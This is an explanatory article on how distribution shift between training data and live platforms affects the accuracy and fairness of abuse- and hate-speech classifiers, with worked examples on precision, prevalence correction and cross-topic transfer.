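# Distribution shift and unequal performance in abuse-detection classifiers

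## How abuse classifiers are built, tested and put to use

An abuse-detection classifier is a program that estimates how likely a piece of text is to be abusive. Social media platforms, newspapers with comment sections and companies that run chatbots use these programs to find hate speech, threats, insults and harassment in more text than human moderators could read. Perspective API, a free service from the Alphabet subsidiary Jigsaw, processed 500 million requests a day in 2021. "Abuse" includes hate speech, which attacks people for belonging to a group, such as a religion or an ethnicity, and toxicity, a broader category that covers any comment rude enough to drive someone out of a discussion.

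Developers train, tune and test a classifier on development data, which is text that people have already labelled as abusive or not. After release, the classifier scores other text, the deployment data, which is rarely like the development data. Any difference between the two in how texts and labels occur together is a distribution shift. Shift matters because an accuracy figure holds only for text similar to the text it was measured on. The extra errors that shift causes can also fall more heavily on some people than on others, which is a particular concern for minority groups.

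### From score to decision

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes how a website typically uses a commercial moderation service. The site sends a comment to the service, which returns a set of scores, often one for each type of abuse. The site's operators choose a threshold and decide whether to delete comments that score above it, hold them, put them behind an age barrier, stop recommending them or pass them to a human moderator. Some sites send only the comments near the threshold to a moderator. Jigsaw advises against full automation, but a small blog with no moderators may automatically delete every comment that scores above the threshold.

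*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) calls a program that returns a score between 0 and 1 a soft classifier, and one that returns a yes or a no a hard classifier. Applying a threshold to the score turns a soft classifier into a hard one. What a score means depends on the training labels. For *Ex Machina* (2016), Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon had at least ten crowd workers judge each of about 116,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. When they trained a classifier on the majority verdict, a score of 0.7 meant an estimated 70% chance that most annotators would call the comment a personal attack. When they trained it on the share of annotators who saw an attack, 0.7 meant that an estimated 70% of annotators would call it one. A threshold chosen for one kind of score will therefore not work the same way for the other.

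The decisions can go wrong in two ways, and a small invented example shows how people count them. Suppose a site scores 1,000 comments, of which 100 are abusive:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not abusive | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The 80 abusive comments that the classifier flags are true positives, and the 20 it misses are false negatives. The true positive rate, also called recall, is 80/100, or 80%, and the false negative rate is the remaining 20%. The 45 harmless comments it flags are false positives, so the false positive rate is 45/900, or 5%. Precision, the share of flagged comments that are abusive, is 80/125, or 64%. More than a third of the flags are wrong despite the low false positive rate, because harmless comments outnumber abusive ones nine to one.

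F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80), or about 0.71. Researchers often report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the abusive and harmless classes (here about 0.84). Plain accuracy is 93.5%, but a program that flagged nothing would score 90%. Averages over classes can hide poor performance on one of them. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, report an overall F1 of 0.90 for a classifier that sorts tweets into hateful, merely offensive and neither. For the hateful class, its precision was 0.44 and its recall 0.61.

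These figures are for a single threshold. If the site raises the threshold until it flags only 60 comments, 50 of them abusive, precision rises to 83% and recall falls to 50%. Plotting precision against recall at every possible threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is the average precision. A classifier that ranks every abusive text above every harmless one scores 1, while one that ranks them at random scores roughly the prevalence (the share of texts that are abusive, 0.10 in this example). A related measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen abusive text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

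A classifier can be good at ranking hateful texts above harmless ones and still make poor decisions at a given threshold. Hartmann and colleagues tested Perspective on ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly machine-written hate that avoids slurs, and found an AUC of 83%. At the threshold they used, Perspective flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts but missed 75% of the hateful ones.

### Where the labelled text comes from

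Abuse is rare, so development data built by having people label a random sample of posts will contain few examples of it. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, cite estimates that abuse makes up 0.1% to 3% of random tweets and 0.001% to 8% of content across platforms. For hate speech alone, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDay*, found an average of 0.7% in random samples from a single day of Twitter.

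Wulczyn and colleagues started with a random sample of 37,611 Wikipedia comments. Only 0.9% were personal attacks, so more than 370,000 individual judgements yielded roughly 340 examples. They then turned to users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, and took five comments from around the time of each block. This added 78,126 comments, of which 16.9%, or some 13,000, were attacks. Most developers enrich their data in a similar way, by sampling where they expect to find abuse.

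Keyword search is the other common way to collect training data. Davidson and colleagues searched Twitter for words and phrases that internet users had reported as hate speech to the website Hatebase. They collected the full timelines of the 33,458 Twitter users they found, 85.4 million tweets in all, and drew about 25,000 tweets that contained a listed term. Coders judged only 5% of these to be hate speech. Some 76% were offensive but not hateful, and some of the rest were included only because the list contained words like "bird" and "charlie". Almost all the harmless tweets used to train a classifier on this collection therefore contain a listed term.

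The search terms also determine which topics the abuse covers. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, examined six well-known datasets and found that none was a purely random sample. Some added likely abuse to a random sample, while others were built entirely around topics the researchers chose. A Twitter dataset by Waseem and Hovy, then the most used in the field, was one of the latter. It held so many sexist tweets about women as football commentators that "commentator", "football" and "announcer" were among the words most strongly tied to the abusive label. Such words are shortcuts, meaning that they predict the label in the development data but do not determine it. Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on this dataset and ran it on 500 new tweets mentioning football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, but the researchers judged at most 5% to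 be abusive.

Training datasets typically contain a much higher share of abuse than platforms do. *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review* covers 63 training datasets and puts the average share of abusive content at 36.7%, while the share on platforms is probably under 1%. Over-sampling abuse is hard to avoid, but researchers can still use the sample to make estimates about the platform if they record how likely each text was to be included. *A large-scale crowdsourced analysis of abuse against women journalists and politicians* (2019) describes a sample that deliberately over-represents tweets that automatic tools had marked as probable abuse, then weights each tweet to correct for this. If suspicious tweets were ten times as likely to be included, each counts a tenth as much in any estimate about Twitter as a whole. The weighting works only if the sample started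 from a random draw, which a keyword search does not provide.

### Tests before release

The standard test of a classifier uses a held-out split, a random sample of the labelled texts that developers keep out of training. Wulczyn and colleagues, for example, divided their texts at random in the ratio 3:1:1 for training, choosing settings and testing. Yin and Zubiaga (2021) point out in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* that this method assumes the training texts, the test texts and all future texts come from the same distribution. Shuffling makes the training and test texts alike but does nothing to make future texts resemble them. In the Waseem and Hovy dataset, a single account wrote 99% of the racist tweets. A random split puts that account's tweets in both the training and test sets, so a classifier can pass the test by picking up one person's style and favourite subjects.

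A harder test is to run the classifier on a dataset that someone else collected. In the studies that Yin and Zubiaga review, this often lowers macro F1 by around 30 points, although the losses for BERT, a widely used Google language model, ranged from 2 to 30 points. Wiegand and colleagues also found uneven results. Their classifier scored 80.5 when they trained and tested it on the Waseem and Hovy data, but between 53 and 62 when they tested it on five other datasets. When they trained it on Wikipedia comments and tested it on a nearly random Twitter sample, however, it scored 85.8.

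A drop of this kind is hard to interpret because the two datasets may differ in how they define abuse, in their topics and in their proportion of abuse. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko trained a classifier to find "toxic" Wikipedia comments and tested it on several categories of tweet. It did best on tweets labelled "abusive" and worst on tweets labelled "sexist", partly because the labels are defined differently. The second dataset in such tests is usually enriched too, so it may be no closer than the first to what a platform will receive.

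Another approach, borrowed from software engineering, is functional testing, which checks whether a classifier gives the right output on short texts written to probe one ability at a time. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built the best-known set for hate speech, *HateCheck*, choosing its 29 tests after reviewing past research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen tests cover ways of expressing hate, such as threats, slurs or disguised spellings, and eleven cover harmless texts that resemble hate. Most cases come from templates, so "I hate [IDENTITY]" appears once for each of seven groups, including women, Muslims and disabled people. The harmless contrasts include "I love immigrants". Five annotators checked every case, and the researchers dropped those with unclear labels, leaving 3,728.

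Held-out scores can conceal both differences between classifiers and failures they share. Röttger and colleagues trained two BERT classifiers on different Twitter datasets and got almost the same macro F1 on held-out data, 70.8 and 70.3. On neutral statements such as "We are a group of [IDENTITY]", one was right 21% of the time and the other 59%. On negated hate ("No [IDENTITY] deserves to die"), they were right only 13% and 12% of the time, and Perspective only 4%. The models also mislabelled as hateful most counter speech, in which people quote or refer to hate to condemn it.

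Passing is weaker evidence than failing because, as Röttger and colleagues say, a good result shows only that a particular weakness is absent. The cases average fewer than nine words, and more than two thirds are hateful, so the overall score does not predict accuracy on a platform. The models that Tonneau and colleagues tried did far better on HateCheck than on real tweets. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the idea to ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs (slurs that members of the insulted group use among themselves), because most of those languages have no direct equivalent.

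### Four kinds of shift

Write x for a text and y for its correct label. The joint distribution P(x, y) says how often each combination occurs, and there are two ways to take it apart:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

The first version combines how common each text is with how likely that text is to be abusive. The second combines the prevalence of abuse with what abusive and harmless texts look like. The usual kinds of shift differ in which of these parts change and which stay the same.

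In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) does not. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses the example of medical diagnosis, where a disease can become more common while its symptoms stay the same. On a forum, abuse might fall from 4% of comments to 1% while the remaining abuse reads as it did before. At a given threshold, the true and false positive rates would stay the same, because each is calculated within a single class, but precision would fall. González and colleagues note that label shift has many other names in the literature, including prior probability shift and target shift.

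Covariate shift is a change in P(x), the distribution of texts, while P(y | x), the probability of each label given the text, stays fixed. Suppose a newspaper applies a classifier built on tweets to long reader comments. A moderator would give any particular text the same label in either place, but the mix of texts is different. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) uses a similar example of two social media platforms. Covariate shift would not harm a perfect classifier, but a real one learns from a limited set of texts and may do badly on kinds of text that were scarce in that set.

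In concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same text now has a different correct label. In the textbook version, P(x) stays fixed. For example, a platform might change its rules so that deliberately misgendering a trans user counts as hate speech. Posts from the day after the change are much like those from the day before, and the classifier gives the same scores, but some of its decisions are now wrong.

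In subpopulation shift, the groups of texts stay the same but their shares of the data change. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of test datasets for distribution shift, treat the data as a mixture, P = Σ q_d P_d, where P_d is the distribution within group d and q_d is that group's share. For example, a classifier might be 70% accurate on comments about Muslims and 95% accurate on everything else. If comments about Muslims rise from 2% to 15% of the total after a news event, overall accuracy falls from 94.5% to about 91%, which few people would notice. But errors on comments about Muslims rise from 6 to 45 in every thousand comments. Because overall accuracy can hide this change, Koh and colleagues judge a toxicity classifier by its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on whichever combination of group and label it handles worst. This measure does not depend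 on the groups' shares.

The categories overlap. Subpopulation shift is a form of covariate shift if the text alone determines which group it belongs to, and it is label shift if the groups are just the abusive and the harmless texts. In practice, different shifts also tend to occur together. When a classifier trained on the enriched Wikipedia data is applied to ordinary Wikipedia comments, the prevalence of abuse falls from 11.7% to 0.9%, and the comments no longer come mostly from people in the middle of a dispute that got them blocked.

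Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, notes that researchers have criticised pure label shift and pure covariate shift as too narrow for common tasks, and analyses a broader class called factorizable joint shift. In this class, the ratio of a labelled text's probability in deployment to its probability in development is a product h(x) g(y), with one factor for the text and one for the label. Setting h to 1 gives label shift, setting g to 1 gives covariate shift, and any shift of this form amounts to one followed by the other. If the deployment texts are unlabelled, one cannot determine h and g without further constraints.

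### Speakers and targets

A text's speaker group is the group whose members wrote it, and its target group is the group it is about or directed at. Hartmann and colleagues use "over-moderation" for false positives, which take down or hide something a person was entitled to say, and "under-moderation" for false negatives, which leave abuse in place for the people it is aimed at.

The same classifier can miss hate against a group and wrongly flag harmless posts about that group. Hartmann and colleagues put more than five million queries to five commercial services in 2024 and found that the services often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate. All five missed much of the hate that avoids explicit wording, especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people. They also wrongly flagged counter speech, reclaimed slurs and harmless content related to LGBTQIA+, Black, Jewish and Muslim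 people. If the word "gay" raises the score, a man who uses it to describe his own life may be flagged, while an insult that never names its target may not be. Changing the score threshold for removing posts cannot fix both errors, because a higher threshold lets more hate through and a lower one removes more harmless posts.

In extreme cases, a service may barely distinguish harmful texts from harmless ones. Google's general text service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 harmless texts. It would still score very well on a test that measured only how much antisemitism it caught.

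Harm to speakers is the harder of the two to measure. The group labels in most test data, including HateCheck and the data behind the Hartmann audit, record who a text is about, not who wrote it. Of the 63 datasets in *Directions in abusive language training data*, only four fully describe the people who wrote the texts, and all four consist of texts written for the dataset. To test whether a classifier silences a particular group of speakers, researchers therefore often have to infer a writer's group from clues in the text, such as features of African American English.

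## When abuse is rarer in use than in the training data

Training datasets contain a far higher share of abuse than platforms do. If that is the only difference between them, the shift is a pure label shift. Writing π for prevalence, and "dev" and "dep" for development and deployment data, the exact definition is:

P_dev(x | y) = P_dep(x | y) for every text x and label y, while π_dev ≠ π_dep

The true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) then carry over to deployment, but precision does not.

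### What happens to precision

Out of all texts, the classifier correctly flags a share TPR·π and wrongly flags a share FPR·(1 − π), so:

precision = TPR·π / (TPR·π + FPR·(1 − π))

The figures below are for the classifier from the earlier example, with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.05, run on 10,000 comments. The lower prevalence is the average that Tonneau and colleagues found for hate speech on Twitter.

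| Prevalence | Abusive comments flagged | Harmless comments flagged | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,400 of 3,000 | 350 of 7,000 | 87% | 90.5% |
| 0.7% | 56 of 70 | about 497 of 9,930 | 10% | 94.9% |

The classifier is identical in both rows, yet nine flags in ten are now wrong. Accuracy still rises because the classifier does better on harmless comments, which now make up a larger share of the total. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives a more extreme example, with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1. As prevalence falls from 50% to 0.1%, precision drops from 0.889 to 0.008 and accuracy rises from 0.85 to 0.90.

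The formula is easier to use as odds. The odds that a flag is right equal TPR/FPR, here 16, multiplied by the odds that a text is abusive. At a prevalence of 0.7%, harmless texts outnumber abusive ones by 142 to 1, so TPR/FPR must reach 142 for half the flags to be right. If the TPR is 0.8, the FPR must be about 0.56%. At that rate, a test set with 1,000 harmless texts would produce only five or six false positives, too few to measure the FPR well.

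*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) recommends plotting precision against prevalence, with prevalence on a logarithmic scale, to see whether a classifier is fit for use. Its example is a classifier with a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.001. By the formula, 81% of its flags would be right at a prevalence of 0.7%, but it would find only 60% of the abuse.

### Why average precision is hard to compare

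Average precision also depends on prevalence, since it averages precision over all levels of recall. A random ranking scores about the prevalence π, because about that share of the texts above any threshold is abusive. This is about 0.7 on HateCheck, which is mostly hateful, but about 0.007 on a random sample of tweets.

Baygin and colleagues isolate the effect of prevalence with 100 positive and 100 negative scores. They repeat each negative score 99 times, which lowers prevalence from 50% to 1% without changing how the scores in either class are distributed. The area under the ROC curve stays at 0.866, while average precision falls from 0.884 to 0.354, which is still far better than chance. A drop in average precision between two datasets therefore does not prove that the classifier handles the second one worse.

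*Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) proposes restating precision at a common reference prevalence π₀ by multiplying the number of false positives by π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π)). When π is 30% and π₀ is 0.7%, the factor is about 61. The 350 false positives in the table become about 21,300, against 2,400 true positives, so precision is 10%, as before. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) uses the same relationship to predict how the whole curve will move. Both calculations assume that the TPR and FPR stay the same in the new data.

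### The same flag for different groups

Prevalence also differs between groups within the same data. Suppose 20% of the comments about one group and 2% of those about another are abusive, and the classifier has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.05 for both. Flags will be correct 80% of the time for comments about the first group but only about 25% of the time for comments about the second. If a moderator learns to trust flags from comments about the first group and starts deleting flagged comments without reading them, most of the deleted comments about the second group will be harmless.

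This classifier would pass a fairness check that compares error rates, because a harmless comment has the same 5% chance of being wrongly flagged in either group, but it would fail one that compares precision. It cannot pass both as long as prevalence differs between the groups and it flags any harmless comments.

Tonneau and colleagues found that 1.7% of tweets from India and 0.2% of tweets from Kenya were hateful. With the same invented error rates, precision would be 22% in India and 3% in Kenya. The classifier would flag 6.3% of Indian tweets and 5.2% of Kenyan ones, so comparing flag rates would suggest that hate speech was only slightly more common in India, when it was more than eight times as common.

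### Correcting the scores

If a classifier's scores are accurate probabilities for the development data, and the new prevalence is known, Bayes' rule gives the scores they should become. One converts each score to odds and multiplies by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old:

new odds = old odds × [π_dep / (1 − π_dep)] / [π_dev / (1 − π_dev)]

If 30% of the training texts are abusive but only 0.7% of texts in use are, the odds must be multiplied by about 1/61. A score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1, which become 0.148 to 1, or a probability of 13%. A text needs an original score above about 0.984 to be more likely abusive than not. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) points out that operators can adjust either the probabilities or the threshold without retraining the classifier.

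The right threshold also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing an abusive comment is 20 times as bad as flagging a harmless one, flagging every comment with a corrected probability of abuse above 1/21, or 4.8%, minimizes the expected harm. That corresponds to an original score of about 0.75.

The correction does not change the order in which the classifier ranks texts, so average precision on the deployment data stays the same. It helps a site choose a better point on the same precision-recall curve, but raising precision still means missing more abuse.

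The formula also fails if the original scores are not accurate probabilities. In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, Wu and Resnick (2024) had crowd workers label Reddit, Twitter and YouTube comments on news stories. Of the comments that Perspective scored at 0.5, the workers judged fewer than half to be toxic on each platform. Scores like these need recalibrating against human labels before anyone applies the formula.

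### Estimating the new prevalence without labels

A site rarely knows its own prevalence. Counting flags is a poor substitute, because false positives swamp the count when abuse is rare. Black Box Shift Estimation, the method that Lipton and colleagues introduced in 2018, recovers the prevalence from labelled development data and unlabelled deployment texts. It works with any classifier, even a biased or badly calibrated one, and has four steps:

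1. Split the development data in two. Train the classifier on one half and run it on the other to get a confusion matrix, which records what share of all texts has each combination of predicted and true label.
2. Run the classifier on the deployment texts and record the share that receives each predicted label.
3. Find the weight w(y) = P_dep(y) / P_dev(y) for each class that would turn the confusion matrix into those observed shares.
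4. Multiply each class's share of the development data by its weight to get its share of the deployment data.

The third step rests on the fact that error rates within each class carry over under label shift. Writing ŷ for the predicted label, this gives one equation for each possible prediction:

P_dep(ŷ) = Σ_y P_dev(ŷ, y) · w(y)

Suppose the held-out half contains 1,000 texts, 300 of them abusive. The classifier flags 240 of the abusive texts and 35 of the 700 harmless ones. On the live site it flags 6.5% of comments. The two equations are:

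0.240 · w(abusive) + 0.035 · w(harmless) = 0.065

0.060 · w(abusive) + 0.665 · w(harmless) = 0.935

The solution is w(abusive) = 0.067 and w(harmless) = 1.4. Multiplying by the old shares of 30% and 70% gives a new prevalence of 2%, less than a third of the flag rate. With two classes, there is a shortcut:

π_dep = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR) = (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02

Besides label shift, the method requires that every class in the deployment data occur in the development data and that the confusion matrix be invertible, which with two classes means that the TPR and FPR differ. Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimate converges on the true value as both samples grow, and that the error is larger when the classifier separates the classes poorly. They advise building development data with equal numbers from each class, so enrichment can be useful here.

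When abuse is rare, though, the estimates can take a lot of data to converge. In the example, the FPR is measured on 700 harmless texts, so it could be off by about 1.6 percentage points either way. That uncertainty alone means the prevalence could be anywhere from 0 to about 4%. Sampling error can also make a weight negative. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero before using the weights to retrain the classifier.

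Other estimators use the classifier's scores instead of its yes-or-no predictions. The best known, expectation-maximisation, starts with a guess at the prevalence, corrects every score for it, averages the corrected scores to get the next guess, and repeats until the guesses settle. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reports that expectation-maximisation significantly outperforms confusion-matrix methods when the scores are well calibrated, and that the paper's own method, LEIP, does better still.

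The evidence for all these methods comes largely from pictures of digits and everyday objects. Lipton and colleagues, for instance, created their shifts by resampling images according to their labels. This guarantees that each class looks the same before and after the shift, whereas on a platform the content within each class may also change.

### When the harmless posts change too

In hate speech detection, the non-hateful class includes both neutral posts and merely offensive ones, such as insults and swearing. The offensive posts cause many of the errors. Tonneau and colleagues looked at the 50 tweets that the best classifier for each language or country scored as most likely to be hateful, and found that on average 32% were offensive but not hateful.

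Offensive tweets were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the language or country. Label shift is violated when offensive posts make up a different share of the non-hateful class on the platform than in the training data. A high ratio of offensive to hateful tweets isn't enough to show this, since the ratio also rises when hate becomes rarer. In the data of Davidson and colleagues, which came from a keyword search, about 80% of the non-hateful tweets were offensive. In a random sample with 0.7% hate, that share would be only 13% even with 19 offensive tweets for every hateful one. A dataset whose non-hateful examples are mostly neutral would instead have a smaller share of offensive posts than the platform.

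The effect on the estimate can be severe. Suppose the classifier flags 80% of hateful posts, 32% of offensive ones and 2% of neutral ones. If 10% of the non-hateful development texts are offensive, the FPR is 5%, as in the earlier example. The table shows how the estimate changes on a site where 2% of posts are hateful.

| Offensive share of non-hateful posts on the site | Actual FPR | Posts flagged | Estimated prevalence (true value 2%) |
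|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.6% | 4.1% | −1.1%, set to 0 |
| 10%, as in development | 5.0% | 6.5% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 8.0% | 9.4% | 5.9% |

In the last row, the method counts extra swearing as extra hate. Correcting the scores with this estimate would leave them too high, on a site where the classifier already flags too many offensive posts. In the top row, an estimate of zero would reduce every corrected score to zero, and the site would flag nothing.

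Wu and Resnick give a more basic reason to doubt label shift here. The assumption suits cases where the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. Toxicity is closer to the reverse, because a comment's words lead readers to judge it toxic. It may therefore be more reasonable to assume a stable calibration curve, meaning that the share of toxic comments at any given score stays the same. Covariate shift alone does not guarantee a stable curve, since different kinds of text can receive the same score.

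They compared the two assumptions by using labels from August 2021 to estimate the weekly prevalence of toxic comments throughout 2022. The estimates that assumed label shift were more extreme. Towards the end of the year, they showed less toxicity on Twitter than on Reddit, while those that assumed a stable calibration curve showed more. When an update to Perspective lowered many of its scores in May 2022, the label-shift estimates immediately dropped sharply, although the comments themselves had probably not changed much. The other estimates barely moved.

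A wrong assumption causes less error when the classifier is better. In simulations where the calibration curve was stable, the label-shift method with a weak classifier estimated a prevalence of 98% when the true prevalence was 33%. With a strong classifier, it estimated 63% when the true prevalence was 60%.

### What the correction can still do

Prior correction works best when the developers changed the proportion of abusive texts themselves. For example, they might label a random sample from the platform, then keep all the abusive texts and a random tenth of the harmless ones. The texts in each class still resemble those on the platform, so the formula can undo the change. It cannot correct for collecting texts by keyword search, which also changes what the texts in each class look like.

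The correction can also help when the texts within each class change only a little. In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) tested it on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity. They trained a classifier on comments from some articles, tested it on comments from others, and varied the prevalence artificially. Reweighting the scores by an estimate of the new prevalence raised average accuracy from 86.8% to 89.1%. But all the comments came from the same collection, so this was a much milder change than moving from a keyword sample to a live platform. Garg and colleagues observe that the correction's success depends on how the texts within each class shift.

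Before relying on an estimate, a developer can check whether label shift is plausible. Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the development texts by the estimated weights and comparing them with the deployment texts. If only the class mix has changed, the two should match apart from sampling error. If swear words are twice as common on the site as in the reweighted data, something else has changed. Even when the estimate is wrong, a change in the classifier's outputs can warn the developer that the data have shifted. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) found in *Failing Loudly* that this worked for many kinds of shift in images.

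Wu and Resnick advise labelling some of the new data to estimate prevalence. A random sample of 1,000 tweets would contain only about seven hateful ones, so they suggest sampling evenly across the range of classifier scores. The labels show what share of texts is abusive at each score level, and weighting those shares by how common each level is on the platform gives the prevalence. The shares also serve as recalibrated scores, and the method does not require the abusive or the harmless texts to look as they did in the training data.

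## New topics, platforms and targets of abuse

Even if a platform had the same share of abuse as the training data, its users would write about different subjects and people, and in different styles. If the correct label for any given text stays the same, this is a covariate shift, in which P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not.

### Why unfamiliar text causes errors

Training adjusts a classifier to reduce its average error on the development texts, and kinds of text that are rare there barely affect that average. Because language models have millions or billions of parameters, many different settings can fit the development texts about equally well but classify other texts differently.

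Suppose that every abusive comment in a training set contains an insult and every harmless one is about editing an encyclopedia. "Flag comments that contain an insult" and "flag comments that are not about editing" would both get a perfect score on that set. But on a cookery forum, the second rule would flag every recipe.

In principle, developers can correct for covariate shift by giving each training text the weight w(x) = P_dep(x) / P_dev(x), because:

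average error in deployment = Σ_x P_dev(x) · w(x) · error(x)

Suppose comments about a new war make up 10% of a site's traffic but only 0.1% of the training data. Reweighting the training data to match the traffic would give each of these comments a weight of 100. But a training set of 20,000 texts would contain only 20 of them, and the classifier would depend on the quirks of those 20. If the training set contained none, there would be nothing to reweight.

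### Tests on other datasets

The early evidence comes from cross-dataset tests in *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck, 2019), which reported the losses of 2 to 30 points for BERT mentioned earlier. For two of the four Twitter datasets, classifiers trained on one worked well on the other, which the researchers attributed to the similar search terms used to collect the data.

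Some of the larger performance drops in the early literature are partly due to errors in the original evaluations. In their 2021 review, Yin and Zubiaga describe two well-known classifiers whose scores fell by around 30 points on a new dataset. A re-examination found that the original scores were too high because one team had extracted features from the training and test texts together, and the other had duplicated examples before splitting the data.

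Search terms can leave whole kinds of abuse out of a dataset. Yin and Zubiaga (2022), in *Hidden behind the obvious*, counted how many texts in three Twitter datasets contained a slur or swear word from two standard lists:

| Dataset | Texts with a listed word | Hateful or abusive texts without one |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | 99% | 22 of 1,430 |
| Founta and colleagues | 32% | 2,292 of 4,965 |
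| AbuseEval | 15% | 2,163 of 2,927 |

A classifier trained on the Davidson data learns from only 22 examples of hate without a listed word, so it has little basis for recognising such hate elsewhere.

These datasets and models are now old, but the problem persists. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) still reports limited progress on hate speech models that work in unseen domains. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta. Its F1 was about 85% on a set of machine-written hate speech and 56% on comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. F1 depends on how much hate a dataset contains, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. But Detoxify, an older and generally weaker classifier, scored about 72% on the same comments, so the comments alone do not explain Llama Guard's low score.

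### How much of the loss comes from topics

Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko tried to isolate the effect of topic. They sorted about 160,000 Wikipedia comments into 20 topics using a topic model, a program that groups texts by their vocabulary without using the labels. Eleven of the topics, covering 54% of the comments, concerned the running of Wikipedia, with typical words such as "page", "edit" and "article". These eleven topics contained 58% of the harmless comments but only 18% of the toxic ones. Only 21% of the harmless tweets in the test set fell under them.

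When the researchers trained a classifier only on the Wikipedia-specific comments, it wrongly flagged far more harmless tweets than classifiers trained on the other topics did. It treated text as toxic if it was unlike the usual talk about editing. The researchers then removed only the harmless Wikipedia-specific comments from the full dataset. The table shows the share of each kind of tweet that the classifier classified correctly.

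| Tweets | Trained on all comments | Trained without harmless Wikipedia-specific comments |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 94% | 96% |
| Hateful | 62% | 67% |
| Racist | 35% | 40% |
| Sexist | 26% | 30% |
| Harmless | 96% | 97% |

Macro F1 on Wikipedia comments stayed at 0.89, so the classifier lost nothing on its home platform.

Removing the comments also reduced the number of harmless comments for every toxic one from about nine to about four. The researchers had found that such a change alone makes a classifier catch more abuse but wrongly flag more harmless tweets. Here the classifier did better on both abusive and harmless tweets, which suggests that topic has an effect of its own, but the evidence for this is a gain of only one percentage point on harmless tweets.

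The classifier still missed 70% of the sexist tweets, probably in part because the two datasets define abuse differently. Tripling the training set from 10,000 to 30,000 comments, with equal numbers of toxic and harmless ones, did not change accuracy on the tweets.

New topics also arise after a dataset is finished. Zhang and colleagues used a benchmark of six such topics, including Covid masks, vaccines and the 2021 riot at the US Capitol. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, had an F1 of 85.5% on anti-Asian hate but only 39.0% on hate related to masks. The definition of hate speech may again explain part of this gap, because many definitions cover only attacks based on characteristics such as race or religion.

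Even a small amount of training data on the new topics helped. Fine-tuning (further training) Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 540 labelled examples generated by language models raised its F1 on the same benchmark from 61.0% to 76.7%.

### Hate against other targets

A change in the group being attacked can disrupt a classifier as much as a change of topic. For *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022) built ten English collections, each containing hate against one group, such as women, Muslims and Arabs, or Jews. They trained a small version of BERT on each collection and tested each model on all ten. Every collection drew equally on the same four source datasets, and 30% of its texts were hateful, so neither class balance nor the peculiarities of one dataset can explain the results.

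F1 on the hateful class was often over 70 when the training and test targets matched and under 40 when they differed. At a prevalence of 30%, a program that flagged every text would have an F1 of 46.

Classifiers transferred better between groups in the same demographic category. They did particularly badly when trained on hate about race or religion and tested on hate about gender and sexuality. Whether the target group was dominant or marginalised in society mattered less. Differences in vocabulary help explain the poor transfer between categories. "Oven" and "gas" were among the words most typical of antisemitic hate, "terrorist" and "bomb" of hate against Muslims and Arabs, and "bathroom" of hate against LGBTQ+ people. A classifier trained on few examples of antisemitism has little basis for associating "oven" with hate.

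Williams, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *DoDo Learning*, found much better transfer between some targets. They collected 28,000 tweets aimed at British MPs and at footballers in England's top divisions, split equally between men and women in each profession. Annotators labelled each tweet positive, neutral, critical or abusive. The researchers then fine-tuned DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, on tweets aimed at two of the four groups at a time. The table gives macro F1 over the four labels.

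| Test tweets | Trained on the same kind of target | Trained on the other kind | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPs | 0.682 | 0.576 (footballers) | 0.106 |
| Footballers | 0.654 | 0.560 (MPs) | 0.094 |
| Men | 0.718 | 0.690 (women) | 0.028 |
| Women | 0.722 | 0.724 (men) | none |

Each row compares two classifiers on the same tweets, so differences in class balance between test sets don't affect the comparison. Changing the profession lowered performance by about ten points, while changing the gender lowered it by at most three.

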